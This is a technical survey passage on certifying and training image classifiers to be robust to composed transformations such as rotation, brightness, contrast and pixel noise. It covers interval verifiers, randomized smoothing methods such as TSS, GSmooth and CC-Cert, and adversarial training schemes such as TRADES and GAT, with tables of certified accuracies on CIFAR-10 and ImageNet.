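Proving robustness with these bounds is much harder than writing them, which is easy. In DeepG's test of rotation with scaling, the upper and lower bounds were 0.010 apart on average at the 0.01 tolerance. Noise of 8/255 would widen that gap by 0.063, and finer cells can't reduce the added width. The verifier has to prove robustness to the full noise ball around every permitted rotation and contrast. DeepG's experiments leave out this kind of noise, as do those of Batten, Cohen and Durand, so their certified percentages don't apply to the running example.

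Flow is harder to include because it has 2,048 parameters, too many to split, and its effect depends on the image. One valid approach is to give each pixel an interval from the lowest to the highest value within the distance that the flow can shift it. This adds almost no width to the intervals in a flat area such as clear sky. At a sharp edge, though, an interval can cover most of the range from black to white, and the verifier then has to allow every edge pixel to change independently.

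### Why a failed proof doesn't show a vulnerability

A verifier computes a lower bound on the margin, which may be far below the true minimum. Suppose the smallest margin over all permitted images is 0.4, so the classifier is robust. If approximations lower the bound by 0.6, the verifier returns −0.2 and fails to prove robustness. Some of this gap comes from images that the enclosure contains but no permitted parameters produce, and some from how the verifier approximates the network.

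The loss can be large. For the composition of rotation and shear on CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 54.2% of the correctly classified images, and Batten and colleagues later certified 66.0% on the same benchmark. The classifier hadn't improved, so many of the images that DeepG failed to certify were in fact robust. The random attack fooled only 5.6%. True robustness on this composition therefore lies somewhere between 66.0% and 94.4% of those images, and neither bound is a good estimate.

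Training can also change the share of images that can be certified far more than the share that an attack fools. Balunovic and colleagues trained digit classifiers on randomly shifted images and tested them on shifts of up to 2 pixels. The attack fooled one of these networks on 4.0% of images, and DeepG certified 46.5%. When they also trained against pixel noise, the attack succeeded on 1.0% and DeepG certified 77.0%. They added the noise training because slack in the pixel bounds acts like noise, so a network that tolerates noise also tolerates loose bounds.

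Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the label or finds an input that breaks it. But completeness applies to the enclosure, so that input may be an image that no rotation or contrast change can produce. The classifier has a real failure only if some permitted parameters produce an image that it gets wrong. Complete verifiers also run out of time. Durand and colleagues certified no traffic-sign images, but 178 of the 600 tests timed out.

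Cells where the proof fails can still narrow the search for an attack. If the proof for a photograph succeeds in 197 of 200 cells, any misclassification must lie in the other three. An attack can search only those three, and if it finds nothing, the verifier can split them into smaller cells and try the proof again.

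## Certifying robustness by adding random transformations

The verifiers in the previous section trace a set of images through every layer of a network, and their bounds loosen from layer to layer. Randomised smoothing instead takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the input, and derives a guarantee from the size of the majority. The proof uses only these predictions, so the network can be any size.

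### A majority vote over noisy copies

In the original version, the random change is Gaussian noise. Each value of the image gets its own random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The base classifier f labels every noisy copy, and the smoothed classifier g returns the most common label. Suppose f returns "cat" on a share of at least p_A of all possible copies, and any other single label on at most p_B. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that g then returns "cat" for every image within Euclidean distance

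$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

of the original. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. Programs usually bound only p_A and set p_B to 1 − p_A, which gives r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.32.

The proof relies on the fact that moving the image by a distance d also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. In the worst case, the copies that f gets wrong all lie on the side the adversary moves towards. Even then, the share of votes for "cat" is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, "cat" keeps at least 68% of the votes after a move of 0.2 and at least half after a move of 0.32.

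Nobody can classify every possible noisy copy, so a program estimates p_A from a sample. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, use the standard procedure:

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify a larger, fresh batch and count the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first batch would bias the count upwards.
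3. Compute a lower limit for p_A that is too high with probability at most α, often 0.1%.
4. If the limit exceeds 0.5, report the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The sample size caps the radius. If all n copies get the same label, the lower limit on that label's probability is α^(1/n). With α = 0.1%, a unanimous vote gives a radius of 1.50σ for 100 copies, 3.20σ for 10,000, and only 3.81σ for 100,000.

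This cap makes the noise in the running example very hard to certify. Noise of 8/255 can have a Euclidean norm of 1.74, which is 6.96σ at σ = 0.25. Raising σ helps only if f can still classify the noisier copies correctly, and ordinary networks can't. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes the poor accuracy of many smoothed classifiers to this weakness. The usual remedy is to train f on noisy images.

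### Random parameters instead of random pixels

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, replace the pixel noise with random transformation parameters. For brightness, g classifies x + β for many random numbers β, each added to the whole image. If an adversary has already brightened the photograph by γ, the copies become

$$(x+\gamma)+\beta = x+(\gamma+\beta).$$

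Two brightness shifts combine into one, so an adversary who shifts the brightness by γ only moves the bell curve of β by γ. The earlier proof then applies with brightness in place of pixel distance, so g keeps its label whenever |γ| < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.2 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.256, which covers the ±0.2 that Hsiung and colleagues allow. A brightness change of 0.2 on a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean norm of 11.1 in pixel space, far beyond any radius that pixel noise could certify.

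Clipping breaks this argument. If the adversary brightens a pixel from 0.9 to 1.1 and the file stores 1, a random change of −0.2 then gives 0.8. Without clipping, the two shifts would cancel and give 0.9. The certificate therefore covers only brightness changes without clipping, and most image files can't store values below 0 or above 1.

### Interpolated rotations do not combine

Rotations of points add up just as brightness shifts do, but rotating a stored image requires interpolating between pixels, so two successive rotations don't exactly match one rotation by the total angle. A photograph rotated twice by 15 degrees is blurrier than one rotated once by 30 degrees. The randomly rotated copies of an already rotated photograph therefore differ from the copies of the original at shifted angles, and the proof fails.

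A deployed system may receive an image that has already been altered, without seeing the original. If the alteration is pixel noise, a certificate with a large enough radius around the received image also covers the original. But turning a rotated image back doesn't restore the original, so robustness around the rotated image doesn't establish the original's label.

Fischer and colleagues measure the discrepancy as the Euclidean norm of

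$$T_\beta(T_\gamma(x)) - T_{\beta+\gamma}(x),$$

where T includes the interpolation. If it never exceeds E, a classifier that tolerates any pixel change up to E can't tell the two images apart, and the proof works again. They build such a classifier by ordinary smoothing, so their system holds one vote inside another. For each random angle, an inner vote over pixel noise produces a label, and an outer vote counts those labels. If the bound fails for a fraction ρ of the random angles, they subtract ρ from p_A and add it to p_B before computing the radius.

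Their three kinds of guarantee differ in how they treat E:

- The heuristic version ignores the discrepancy and proves nothing, but it is a cheap defence. Against the worst of 100 random rotations within 30 degrees, it raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 26% to 85%, at about one second per image.
- The distributional version supports a statement about accuracy on new images in general. One variant bounds E separately for each untouched test photograph. The other estimates a single E in advance, expects it to hold for about 99% of images, and can therefore also certify a received image with that reservation.
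- The individual version certifies a received image without the original. It works out an interval for every pixel of every photograph that could have produced the image, then bounds the discrepancy over all of them.

On CIFAR-10, the distributional variant with a separate bound for each image certified 37% of images for rotations within 10 degrees and, with different settings, 22% within 30 degrees. These numbers come from a corrected version of the work, because a bug affected the published ones. With 50 angles and 15,000 noisy copies of each, one certificate requires 750,000 classifications, which take about 90 seconds. The individual variant has results only for handwritten digits, where it certified 81% of attacked digits for rotations within 10 degrees and 59% for shifts of up to one pixel along each axis.

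Compositions add a difficulty unrelated to interpolation. The angles of two rotations add up, as do two shifts, but the parameters of a rotation combined with a shift do not, because the rotation also turns the shift.

### Transformations that combine less neatly

The theory behind *TSS* replaces addition with a weaker requirement. A transformation φ is resolvable if applying it with parameter α and then β always equals applying it once with some parameter γ_α(β), where γ_α is smooth and reversible. Brightness followed by contrast qualifies. Write the contrast factor as e^k, so that k = 0 changes nothing. Two rounds then give

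$$e^{k_2}\big(e^{k_1}(x+b_1)+b_2\big)=e^{k_1+k_2}\big(x+b_1+e^{-k_1}b_2\big).$$

The contrast parameters add, but the adversary's contrast change rescales the later brightness change. If the adversary darkens the photograph by a factor of 0.7, the random brightness changes act as if spread 1.43 times as widely. *TSS* corrects for this by lowering p_A, the guaranteed share, before computing the certificate. A share of 99% falls to 92.9% at a contrast factor of 0.7 and to 98.7% at 1.3. The condition only gets harder to meet as the changes grow, so checking two corners of the parameter box certifies the whole box.

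Gaussian blur is also resolvable, because the squared radii of successive blurs add. Whole-pixel shifts that fill the gap with a reflection of the image are resolvable, as is the composition of blur, shift, brightness and contrast. Shifts with black borders are not resolvable, because the content that leaves the frame is lost, but a program can try them all.

### Covering the angles between samples

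Rotation and scaling need another route, and here *TSS* doesn't randomise the angle at all. It rotates the photograph to N fixed angles α₁ to α_N and runs the pixel-noise vote at each. Every vote certifies a ball of images around one rotated photograph. If the balls are large enough to contain all the rotated photographs in between, the label holds for the whole range. The distance they have to bridge is

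$$\max_{\alpha}\ \min_i\ \|\phi(x,\alpha)-\phi(x,\alpha_i)\|_2 .$$

*TSS* calls this the interpolation error, but it differs from the discrepancy that Fischer and colleagues bound. They compare an image interpolated twice with one interpolated once, and some of the blur from interpolation remains however many angles a program samples. *TSS* compares two images that are each interpolated once, so the distance shrinks towards zero as the angles get closer together. This probably explains much of the difference in results. *TSS* certified 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations within 30 degrees.

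To compute a valid upper bound M on this distance, the program rotates and compares images at a second, finer set of angles, without running the network. A Lipschitz term, as in DeepG, accounts for the angles between these finer ones. One CIFAR-10 setting uses 556 coarse angles with 200 finer ones per interval, and the whole computation takes under two seconds. M doesn't depend on the network, so a designer can reuse it for every model.

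The votes take much longer because each coarse angle can require up to 10,000 noisy copies. *TSS* saves time by sampling in batches and moving to the next angle as soon as the certified radius exceeds M. It stops if any angle fails.

### Rotation, brightness and noise together

To certify a rotation or scaling followed by a brightness change and extra pixel noise, the vote adds two random changes to each copy: pixel noise with standard deviation σ, and one brightness shift for the whole image with standard deviation σ_b. The label is guaranteed if

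$$R>\sqrt{(M+r)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_b^2}\,b_0^2}.$$

R is the smallest certified radius among the sampled angles or scales, computed with the formula at the start of this section. M is the bound on the distance between samples, r is the largest Euclidean norm of the adversary's extra noise, and b₀ is the largest brightness change.

M and r add directly because both are pixel changes and may point in the same direction. Brightness has its own random parameter, so multiplying it by σ/σ_b first converts it to the scale of the pixel noise, and it then combines with M + r as the square root of the sum of their squares.

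Suppose M = 0.3, r = 0.2 and the brightness term (σ/σ_b)b₀ is 0.4. Then R must exceed √(0.5² + 0.4²), about 0.64. Without the extra noise, it need only exceed √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5. At σ = 0.25, the extra noise raises the share of votes required at every angle from 97.7% to 99.5%.

The experiments use r = 0.05, but noise of 8/255 can reach a norm of 1.74, about 35 times as large. With r = 1.74 and M = 0.3, R would have to exceed 2.04 even without a brightness change. A unanimous vote of 10,000 copies reaches that only if σ is at least 0.64, more than the 0.5 that *TSS* uses for rotations on ImageNet. The formula also leaves out contrast. A program could sample contrast factors alongside the angles, but this would multiply the number of votes.

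### Certified accuracy on compositions

The table gives the results of *TSS* for composed transformations, as shares of 500 test images. The last two columns show the accuracy of the smoothed classifier and of an ordinary network under the stronger of two adaptive attacks. Blur is measured by squared radius, and the contrast and brightness limits apply to both increases and decreases.

| Images | Limits | Certified | Smoothed, attacked | Ordinary, attacked |
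|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | contrast 40%, brightness 40% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | blur 1, shift 5 pixels, contrast 10%, brightness 10% | 58.2% | 67.8% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation 10°, brightness 10% | 70.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation 10°, brightness 10%, noise 0.05 | 64.2% | 71.2% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation 30°, brightness 20%, noise 0.05 | 55.2% | 64.0% | 0.4% |
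| CIFAR-10 | scaling 30%, brightness 30%, noise 0.05 | 51.2% | 61.8% | 2.6% |
| ImageNet | contrast 40%, brightness 40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | blur 10, shift 10 pixels, contrast 20%, brightness 20% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 4.0% |
| ImageNet | rotation 30°, brightness 20%, noise 0.05 | 26.6% | 36.4% | 14.0% |
| ImageNet | scaling 30%, brightness 30%, noise 0.05 | 22.6% | 35.6% | 4.8% |

These ranges are far wider than those in DeepG's experiments, where the CIFAR-10 composition with brightness allowed 1 degree of rotation and a brightness change of 0.001. Certified and attacked accuracy differ by at most 15 points in the table, so the certificates are fairly tight.

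Smoothing lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. An ordinary ImageNet network classified 74.4% of them correctly. Smoothing over contrast and brightness kept accuracy at 71% or more, but the pixel noise needed for rotation reduced it to 46.2%. Under attacks using rotation alone, the smoothed classifier was 37.8% accurate and the ordinary network 37.0%. Under attacks using scaling alone, the smoothed classifier was less accurate than the ordinary network (36.4% versus 49.8%), so a user who cared only about attacks that researchers have tried would have no reason to smooth against scaling.

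The noise level σ must be large enough to give useful radii but small enough to keep the photographs recognisable. For ImageNet rotations within 30 degrees, σ = 0.25 certified 9.8% of images, σ = 0.5 certified 30.4%, and σ = 1 certified 20.0%.

*TSS* could in theory handle longer chains of blur, colour changes and warps, but its experiments mostly stop at two transformations. This is partly because adding more produces images that even people find hard to recognise, and partly because each additional warp multiplies the number of samples needed.

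### Transformations without a formula

Zoom blur and pixelation have no convenient rule for combining two applications. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural network to imitate such a transformation. The network has the form H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)), which encodes the parameter θ and the image x separately and adds the two codes. The vote then uses noise of size σ₁ on the parameter and noise of size σ₂ on the sum of the codes.

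With a linear F₁, whose matrix is A₁, the certified radius is

$$R=\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2M^*},\qquad M^*=\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{D^2}{\sigma_2^2}}.$$

D measures how far the transformation departs from simple addition. The code of the transformed image changes at some rate as the adversary's parameter changes, and A₁ is the rate that simple addition would produce. D is the largest gap between these two rates over all permitted parameters. If D is zero, M* is 1/σ₁ and the formula reduces to the one for brightness. If D is 0.2, with σ₁ = 0.25 and σ₂ = 0.1, M* rises from 4 to 4.47 and the radius shrinks by about 11%.

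The imitation isn't exact, so Hao and colleagues reduce the radius in proportion to its largest error. That error and M* must both be true maxima over the permitted parameters, because a search that misses either maximum would overstate the radius.

On CIFAR-10, *GSmooth* certified 44.6% of images under zoom blur, 45.3% under pixelation and 25.0% under defocus blur, none of which *TSS* can handle. For rotations within 10 degrees it certified 65.6%, five percentage points less than *TSS*, whose bound is specific to rotation. The only composition in the experiments is brightness with contrast. Within limits of 40%, *GSmooth* certified 82.5% of CIFAR-10 images, almost the same share as *TSS*.

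### A guarantee for random parameters

All the certificates so far apply to the smoothed classifier g, not the base classifier f, as *Position* (2025) also notes. A system that certifies g but deploys f to save time has no guarantee. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) certifies f itself but makes a weaker claim, that f changes its label with probability below some ε when the transformation's parameters are drawn at random.

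Let Z be the largest change that a random transformation causes in any class probability, and let d be half the gap between the top two probabilities on the original photograph. The label can't change while Z is below d. For any positive t,

$$P(Z\ge d)\ \le\ e^{-td}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{tZ}\right].$$

The program estimates the average on the right-hand side from 200 random transformations and picks the t that gives the lowest bound. It repeats this 30 times, keeps the largest bound and divides it by 0.9. This takes 6,000 transformed copies of the image. Counting failures alone would require at least 10,000 copies with no failures to support ε = 0.0001. Pautov and colleagues report results down to ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

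Such tiny values depend on the assumption that the standard deviation of e^{tZ} is about equal to its mean. Under that assumption, the chance that all 30 estimates are too low is below 3⁻³⁰. If the standard deviation were ten times the mean, the same formula would allow a chance of 55%. If f fails on one angle in a million, 6,000 random draws will miss every failure 99.4% of the time and may contain no sign that failures exist.

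One result suggests that this matters in practice. For scaling with brightness on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the method certified 10.4% of images at ε = 10⁻¹⁰, but only 10.2% survived a coarse grid of transformations. At least one certified image therefore failed on the grid. The failing region can be as small as ε requires, but a violated assumption seems more likely.

Even a correct bound on how often a model fails under random transformations doesn't protect it against an adversary, who will search for a single angle that makes it fail. Pautov and colleagues leave the worst case to future work.

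*TSS* certified 82.4% accuracy for contrast and brightness changes of up to 40%, but in their results a network trained in a similar way, without the vote, kept 0.4% accuracy on a grid with the same limits. The vote and clipping may each account for part of this difference. A contrast factor of 0.6 followed by a brightness change of −0.4 makes every value below 0.67 negative. Clipping turns all those pixels black, whereas *TSS* passes the negative values to the network and so loses no detail.

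### Directions taken from the data

Niazi and colleagues (2026) base the noise on nearby training images instead of a list of transformations. They take the 500 training images nearest to the photograph, find the directions in which these images vary, and add more noise along the directions with more variation. Rescaling those directions to equal length reduces the problem to ordinary smoothing, so the certified set is an ellipsoid that extends further in directions where the neighbouring images vary more. On photographs of faces at σ = 0.5, the method certified 92% of smile classifications, compared with 45% for equal noise in all directions.

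The same σ can produce different amounts of noise in the two methods, because one multiplies the variation among neighbours by σ and the other applies σ to every pixel. The ellipsoid also has at most 499 dimensions, so it leaves out nearly all images, probably including most rotated copies of the photograph. Finally, the guarantee assumes that the noise stays as chosen for the original image. A deployed system would choose neighbours for the altered image it receives, which could change both the noise and the label.

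*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) classifies a radar image by a vote over synthesised new views of it. The method resisted attacks better than ordinary smoothing when both used the same number of classifications. This result comes from tests against attacks and does not certify robustness.

### Smoothing or pixel bounds

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. The times come from different hardware, so only large differences mean much.

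| Method | Model certified | Parameters covered | Chance of a false certificate | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-DeepG | original | every value | none from sampling | 2 to 8 s |
| Fischer and colleagues, distributional | smoothed | every value | 1%, plus images that exceed the error bound | 90 to 350 s |
| *TSS* | smoothed | every value | 0.1% as stated | usually under 200 s |
| Pautov and colleagues | original | random draws | depends on the assumption about Z | 60 to 2,000 s |

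For a small network and a single rotation of up to 10 degrees, pixel bounds are now the better choice. Super-DeepG certified slightly fewer images than *TSS* (65% versus 70.6%, on different networks), but its certificates have no sampling error and its model needs only one classification per prediction. Smoothing works better when the range or the network is larger. In the comparison reported with *TSS*, DeepG certified 10.6% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations within 30 degrees, and no deterministic method could certify rotations on ImageNet.

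A certificate that combines many votes must also account for their combined chance of error. If each of 556 angles had its own 0.1% chance of an overestimate, the chance of at least one could reach 43%. Fischer and colleagues avoid this by dividing the permitted error among their angles. With 10,000 copies per angle, dividing 0.1% by 556 lowers the largest possible radius only slightly, from 3.20σ to about 3.01σ.

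## Training and comparing models under composed perturbations

Attacks and certificates evaluate existing models, but training a more robust model requires choosing which altered images to train on. Experiments show that robustness gained by training against each component separately mostly doesn't carry over to the composition.

### Robustness to each component does not carry over

Rowe and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks that differ in the altered images used for training. Adversarial training runs an attack during training and teaches the network to handle the images it finds. They used a version called TRADES, which minimises

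$$\mathrm{Loss}(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{x'\in t(x)} D(f(x),f(x')).$$

The first term rewards the correct label on the unaltered photograph x. The second penalises the network when its output on the worst altered image x′ differs from its output on x. D measures the difference between two lists of class probabilities, β sets the balance between the terms, and t is the threat model used in training.

These are the accuracies in per cent at β = 6, within the limits given earlier:

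| Trained against | Unaltered | Noise | Rotation + shift | Union | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.68 | 0.00 | 25.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noise | 84.92 | 53.01 | 18.51 | 10.55 | 3.52 |
| Rotation + shift | 94.91 | 0.00 | 81.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Union | 84.72 | 50.66 | 77.39 | 49.86 | 14.25 |
| Composition | 82.77 | 39.84 | 68.01 | 38.62 | 19.40 |
| Alternating | 83.65 | 49.45 | 76.01 | 49.17 | 35.33 |

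The network trained on the union is the fairest test because it does well on both kinds of change. Yet of the images it classifies correctly under each attack alone, it misclassifies roughly seven in ten when the attacks are combined. Union training uses the more damaging of the two altered images, so the network is never trained on a rotated photograph with adversarial noise.

Alternating training does much better. For each training image, it picks at random between noise, a rotation with shift, and both together. The network scores 35.33% on the composition and loses less than a point on the union. Training took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 50 for the union and 47 for compositions alone. This method is faster because it skips the noise search for a third of the images and the search for a rotation and shift for another third.

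A test by Hsiung and colleagues shows the same failure without any noise. They attacked AWP, a leading noise-trained network with 85.4% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 67.5% under hue changes, 83.0% under saturation, 77.0% under rotation, 68.3% under brightness and 70.8% under contrast. Even if no two of these attacks had caused new errors on the same image, the network would have classified 25.0% of the test set correctly under all five. Its accuracy fell to 15.6% when the attack chained the five changes in random order, and to 7.9% when the order was learned. Many images were therefore misclassified only under the combination. Some of them may have been unfair tests, since brightness and contrast at their joint limits can erase detail.

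### Why training on compositions alone does worse

Surprisingly, the network trained only on compositions scores lower on them than the alternating network, at 19.40% against 35.33%. Rowe and colleagues suggest that alternation better balances the kinds of change. Raising β from 3 to 6 lowered the composition-trained network's score from 25.79% to 19.40% but raised the alternating network's score from 33.31% to 35.33%. This may be because requiring identical outputs for a photograph and its worst warped, noisy copy is too strict when applied to every training image.

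Results on handwritten digits are less clear. Training on compositions alone scored higher at β = 1 (55.61% against 49.47%) and slightly higher at β = 3, while alternation scored higher at β = 6 (61.74% against 58.21%). Rowe and colleagues used the same random seed for every experiment, so their results don't show how much scores vary between training runs. The 16-point gap on CIFAR-10 is probably real, but the smaller gaps on digits may only reflect that variation.

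They also measured how far the networks' raw class scores move as the rotation and shift grow. For the ordinary network and the one trained on rotations and shifts, the median image's scores barely changed until the rotation in degrees plus the shift in pixels reached about 20. Both networks still had zero accuracy on the composition, so stable scores under rotation and shift don't ensure robustness to it. The median also doesn't reflect the worst cases, and the ordinary network's accuracy under the worst rotation and shift was only 25.94%.

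### A theorem about linear classifiers

Rowe and colleagues prove that composed perturbations defeat every linear classifier in a simple artificial problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an "image" is a list of d numbers. One informative number equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the others is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, so it is only weakly correlated with the label. The adversary may swap the informative number into any of N positions, which stands in for a rotation or shift, and then change every number by up to 2η.

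A linear classifier can resist either change alone, but no choice of weights works against both together. It can resist noise by ignoring every number except the informative one, whose sign can't flip as long as 2η is below 1. It can resist swaps by giving every number the same weight, so that positions don't matter.

The published proof uses three lemmas, but there is a shorter argument. Suppose the classifier returns the sign of a weighted sum with weights w_j. The adversary moves the informative number to the reachable position with the smallest weight, |w_i|, and pushes every number by 2η against the true label. On average, each faint number now counts against that label by at least η|w_j|. The other N − 1 reachable positions all have weights of at least |w_i|, so the average score in favour of the true label is at most

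$$|w_i|(1-2\eta)-(N-1)\,\eta\,|w_i| = |w_i|\,\bigl(1-\eta(N+1)\bigr).$$

When η(N + 1) is 1 or more, this is never positive, and the classifier is right at most half the time. With 1,024 numbers and η = 1/32, 31 reachable positions are enough to meet this condition. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in either direction along each axis give 49 positions.

The published theorem sets N = d/8 and covers every d ≥ 24. That threshold is too low because an error in the final calculation replaces N + 1 with N + 3. At d = 24, η = 1/√24 and p = 1, a classifier with equal weights on the three reachable positions is still correct 55% of the time. With the correct term, the theorem holds from d = 48, so the error does not matter for images of realistic size.

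The theorem doesn't limit deep networks, which aren't linear. Rowe and colleagues say that a network with enough depth and capacity may avoid this limit, and give the alternating network as an example. The artificial images also lack the structure of photographs. Once the informative number has moved, nothing around it shows where it went, whereas a rotated ship keeps its outline. The result is best read as an explanation of how two harmless changes can combine into a harmful one.

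### Generalised adversarial training

The GAT-f and GAT-fs models from the attack comparisons are products of a method that Hsiung and colleagues call generalised adversarial training (GAT). It minimises the average worst-case loss over the composed set:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{x'\in t(x)}\mathrm{Loss}(f(x'),y)\Bigr].$$

The method finds x′ by running the component-wise attack with seven gradient steps per component and no early stopping, so every image passes through the whole chain. All images in a batch share one order of components, which is random for GAT-f and learned for GAT-fs.

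GAT starts from a network already trained against noise, because training from scratch was unstable and usually gave lower accuracy on unaltered images. It also uses the plain loss above. When Hsiung and colleagues substituted TRADES, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 66.0% to 40.4% under five components and from 18.8% to 3.7% under all six. Using TRADES may help explain the weak result of Rowe and colleagues' composition-trained network, though their alternating network used it too.

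The next table shows ImageNet accuracy in per cent as the adversary gains components. Fast-AT is an inexpensive form of training against noise.

| Components available | Ordinary | Fast-AT | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 53.8 | 60.0 |
| Hue | 50.9 | 27.8 | 51.0 |
| and saturation | 45.8 | 23.9 | 48.2 |
| and rotation | 33.4 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
| and brightness | 25.8 | 7.0 | 42.2 |
| and contrast | 21.1 | 3.6 | 38.9 |
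| and noise of 4/255 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 11.8 |

GAT loses only 12 points between one component and five, while the ordinary network loses 30. Adding noise then costs GAT another 27 points. Much of this drop reflects its weakness to noise, since PGD with noise alone leaves 25.2%. If surviving the noise and surviving the other five components were unrelated, accuracy under all six would be about

$$60.0\%\times\frac{38.9}{60.0}\times\frac{25.2}{60.0}\approx 16.3\%.$$

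The measured 11.8% is lower, so the combination does some damage of its own.

GAT lowers accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs by 16.1 points compared with ordinary training. Most of that loss also occurs with standard noise training, which gives a network of the same architecture 62.4% accuracy, 2.4 points more than GAT. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gives 95.2%, noise training 87.0% and GAT 82.3%. GAT is also less robust to noise than noise training, with AutoAttack accuracy of 38.7% on CIFAR-10 against 49.2%. If the adversary can change only the hue, GAT has no advantage over ordinary training on ImageNet.

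GAT also takes a lot of computation. Training on CIFAR-10 with eight GPUs took 16 hours with random orders and 28 hours with learned orders. The learned orders raised accuracy under all six components by three points. Training on ImageNet took about three days on 64 GPUs.

Training on random changes is an alternative that needs less computation. Hsiung and colleagues generated a CIFAR-10 training set with random rotations and colour changes, then continued training a noise-robust network on it with ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy under the five components other than noise was 47.5%, compared with 8.1% for a network trained only against noise and 67.8% for GAT. Under all six components, it was 9.8%, compared with 1.5% and 20.1%. Random changes provided about two thirds of GAT's gain without noise and somewhat less than half with it. The training set was generated in advance, and drawing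 new random changes at every pass might have worked better.

Training within a limit on perceptual distance doesn't solve the problem either. Neither of the two tested LPIPS-trained networks from Laidlaw and colleagues kept more than 2.5% accuracy under all six components in a learned order. Large hue changes probably lie far outside the LPIPS limit used in that training.

### Whether noise leaderboards misrank models

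Hsiung and colleagues argue that leaderboards based on noise give an incomplete and biased picture of robustness. They took the top ten CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard and compared their AutoAttack ranking with their rankings under composed attacks, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The AutoAttack ranking had a correlation of 0.36 with the ranking under random attack orders and 0.38 with the ranking under learned orders.

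But the two composed rankings had a correlation of only 0.16 with each other, lower than either had with the AutoAttack ranking. Both attacks use the same components and intervals and differ only in how they search for an order, so their rankings should agree closely if the attacks measure a stable property of the models.

The correlations may also be low because the composed rankings are unreliable. If two tests of the same quality have independent errors and correlate at r, even a perfect measure of that quality should correlate with each test at only about √r. With r = 0.16, that ceiling is 0.4. The observed correlations of 0.36 and 0.38 are just below it, so they are compatible with nearly complete agreement between AutoAttack and true composed robustness. With only ten models, they are also compatible with very little agreement, since a rough 95% interval around 0.36 runs from −0.35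 to 0.81.

Choosing only the top ten models makes low correlations more likely, because these models differ little in the quality used to select them. Many composed accuracies are also close to zero, where the models' ranking depends on tenths of a point. The same study's results for four CIFAR-10 networks that share an architecture illustrate this. TRADES and FAT are two more forms of training against noise.

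| Model | AutoAttack (noise) | Six components, random order | Six components, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 56.2% | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| TRADES | 52.5% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| FAT | 51.5% | 6.1% | 1.5% |
| GAT, random orders | 40.0% | 31.2% | 20.1% |

FAT ranks first among the three noise-trained networks under random orders and ties for last under learned orders. Their standard deviations reach 0.3 points under random orders and 0.2 under learned orders, so the networks can't be reliably ranked in either case.

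GAT ranks last under AutoAttack but first by a wide margin under both composed attacks, so a noise leaderboard clearly can misrank a model trained for a different threat. GAT does have an advantage, because its training used the same components and intervals as the test. The evidence supports the claim for models whose training differs, but not for closely matched models near the top of a noise leaderboard.

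Neither the main paper nor its supplement lists the ten models' composed accuracies, so readers can't check how many were near zero. The description also mentions both five-component and six-component attacks but doesn't specify which produced each correlation.

A public benchmark could settle which models are more robust to composed perturbations. *CARBEN* is a website where visitors combine perturbations and see how the image and the models' predictions change. It also has a leaderboard for accuracy under composite attacks. To rank strong models reliably, such a leaderboard would need perturbation intervals narrow enough to keep accuracies well above zero, repeated runs, and a rule that counts an image as robust only if every attack on it fails.

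### Later methods and what they were tested on

Recent work has mostly tried to train one model against many separate attacks with a reasonable amount of computation. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) first measured how training against one attack affects robustness to others. They further trained a noise-robust CIFAR-10 network against one attack at a time. Training against norm-bounded noise improved robustness to most other changes, such as blur or snow, but training against most of those changes reduced robustness to noise.

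Their method treats the choice of attack as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each training step uses one of 21 attacks. An attack's reward is high if the loss under it has recently been falling, and if losses under the other attacks also fell while it was in use. A bonus for rarely used attacks keeps the method from repeatedly choosing the same few.

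On CIFAR-10 it reached an average robust accuracy of 51.79%, compared with 51.41% for choosing attacks at random with fixed probabilities. The difference is about one standard deviation across five runs. On photographs of house numbers the gain was larger, 57.76% compared with 55.91%. PCGrad, which computes all 21 attacks at every step and reconciles their gradients, did slightly better on CIFAR-10 at 52.07% but took about 20 times as long.

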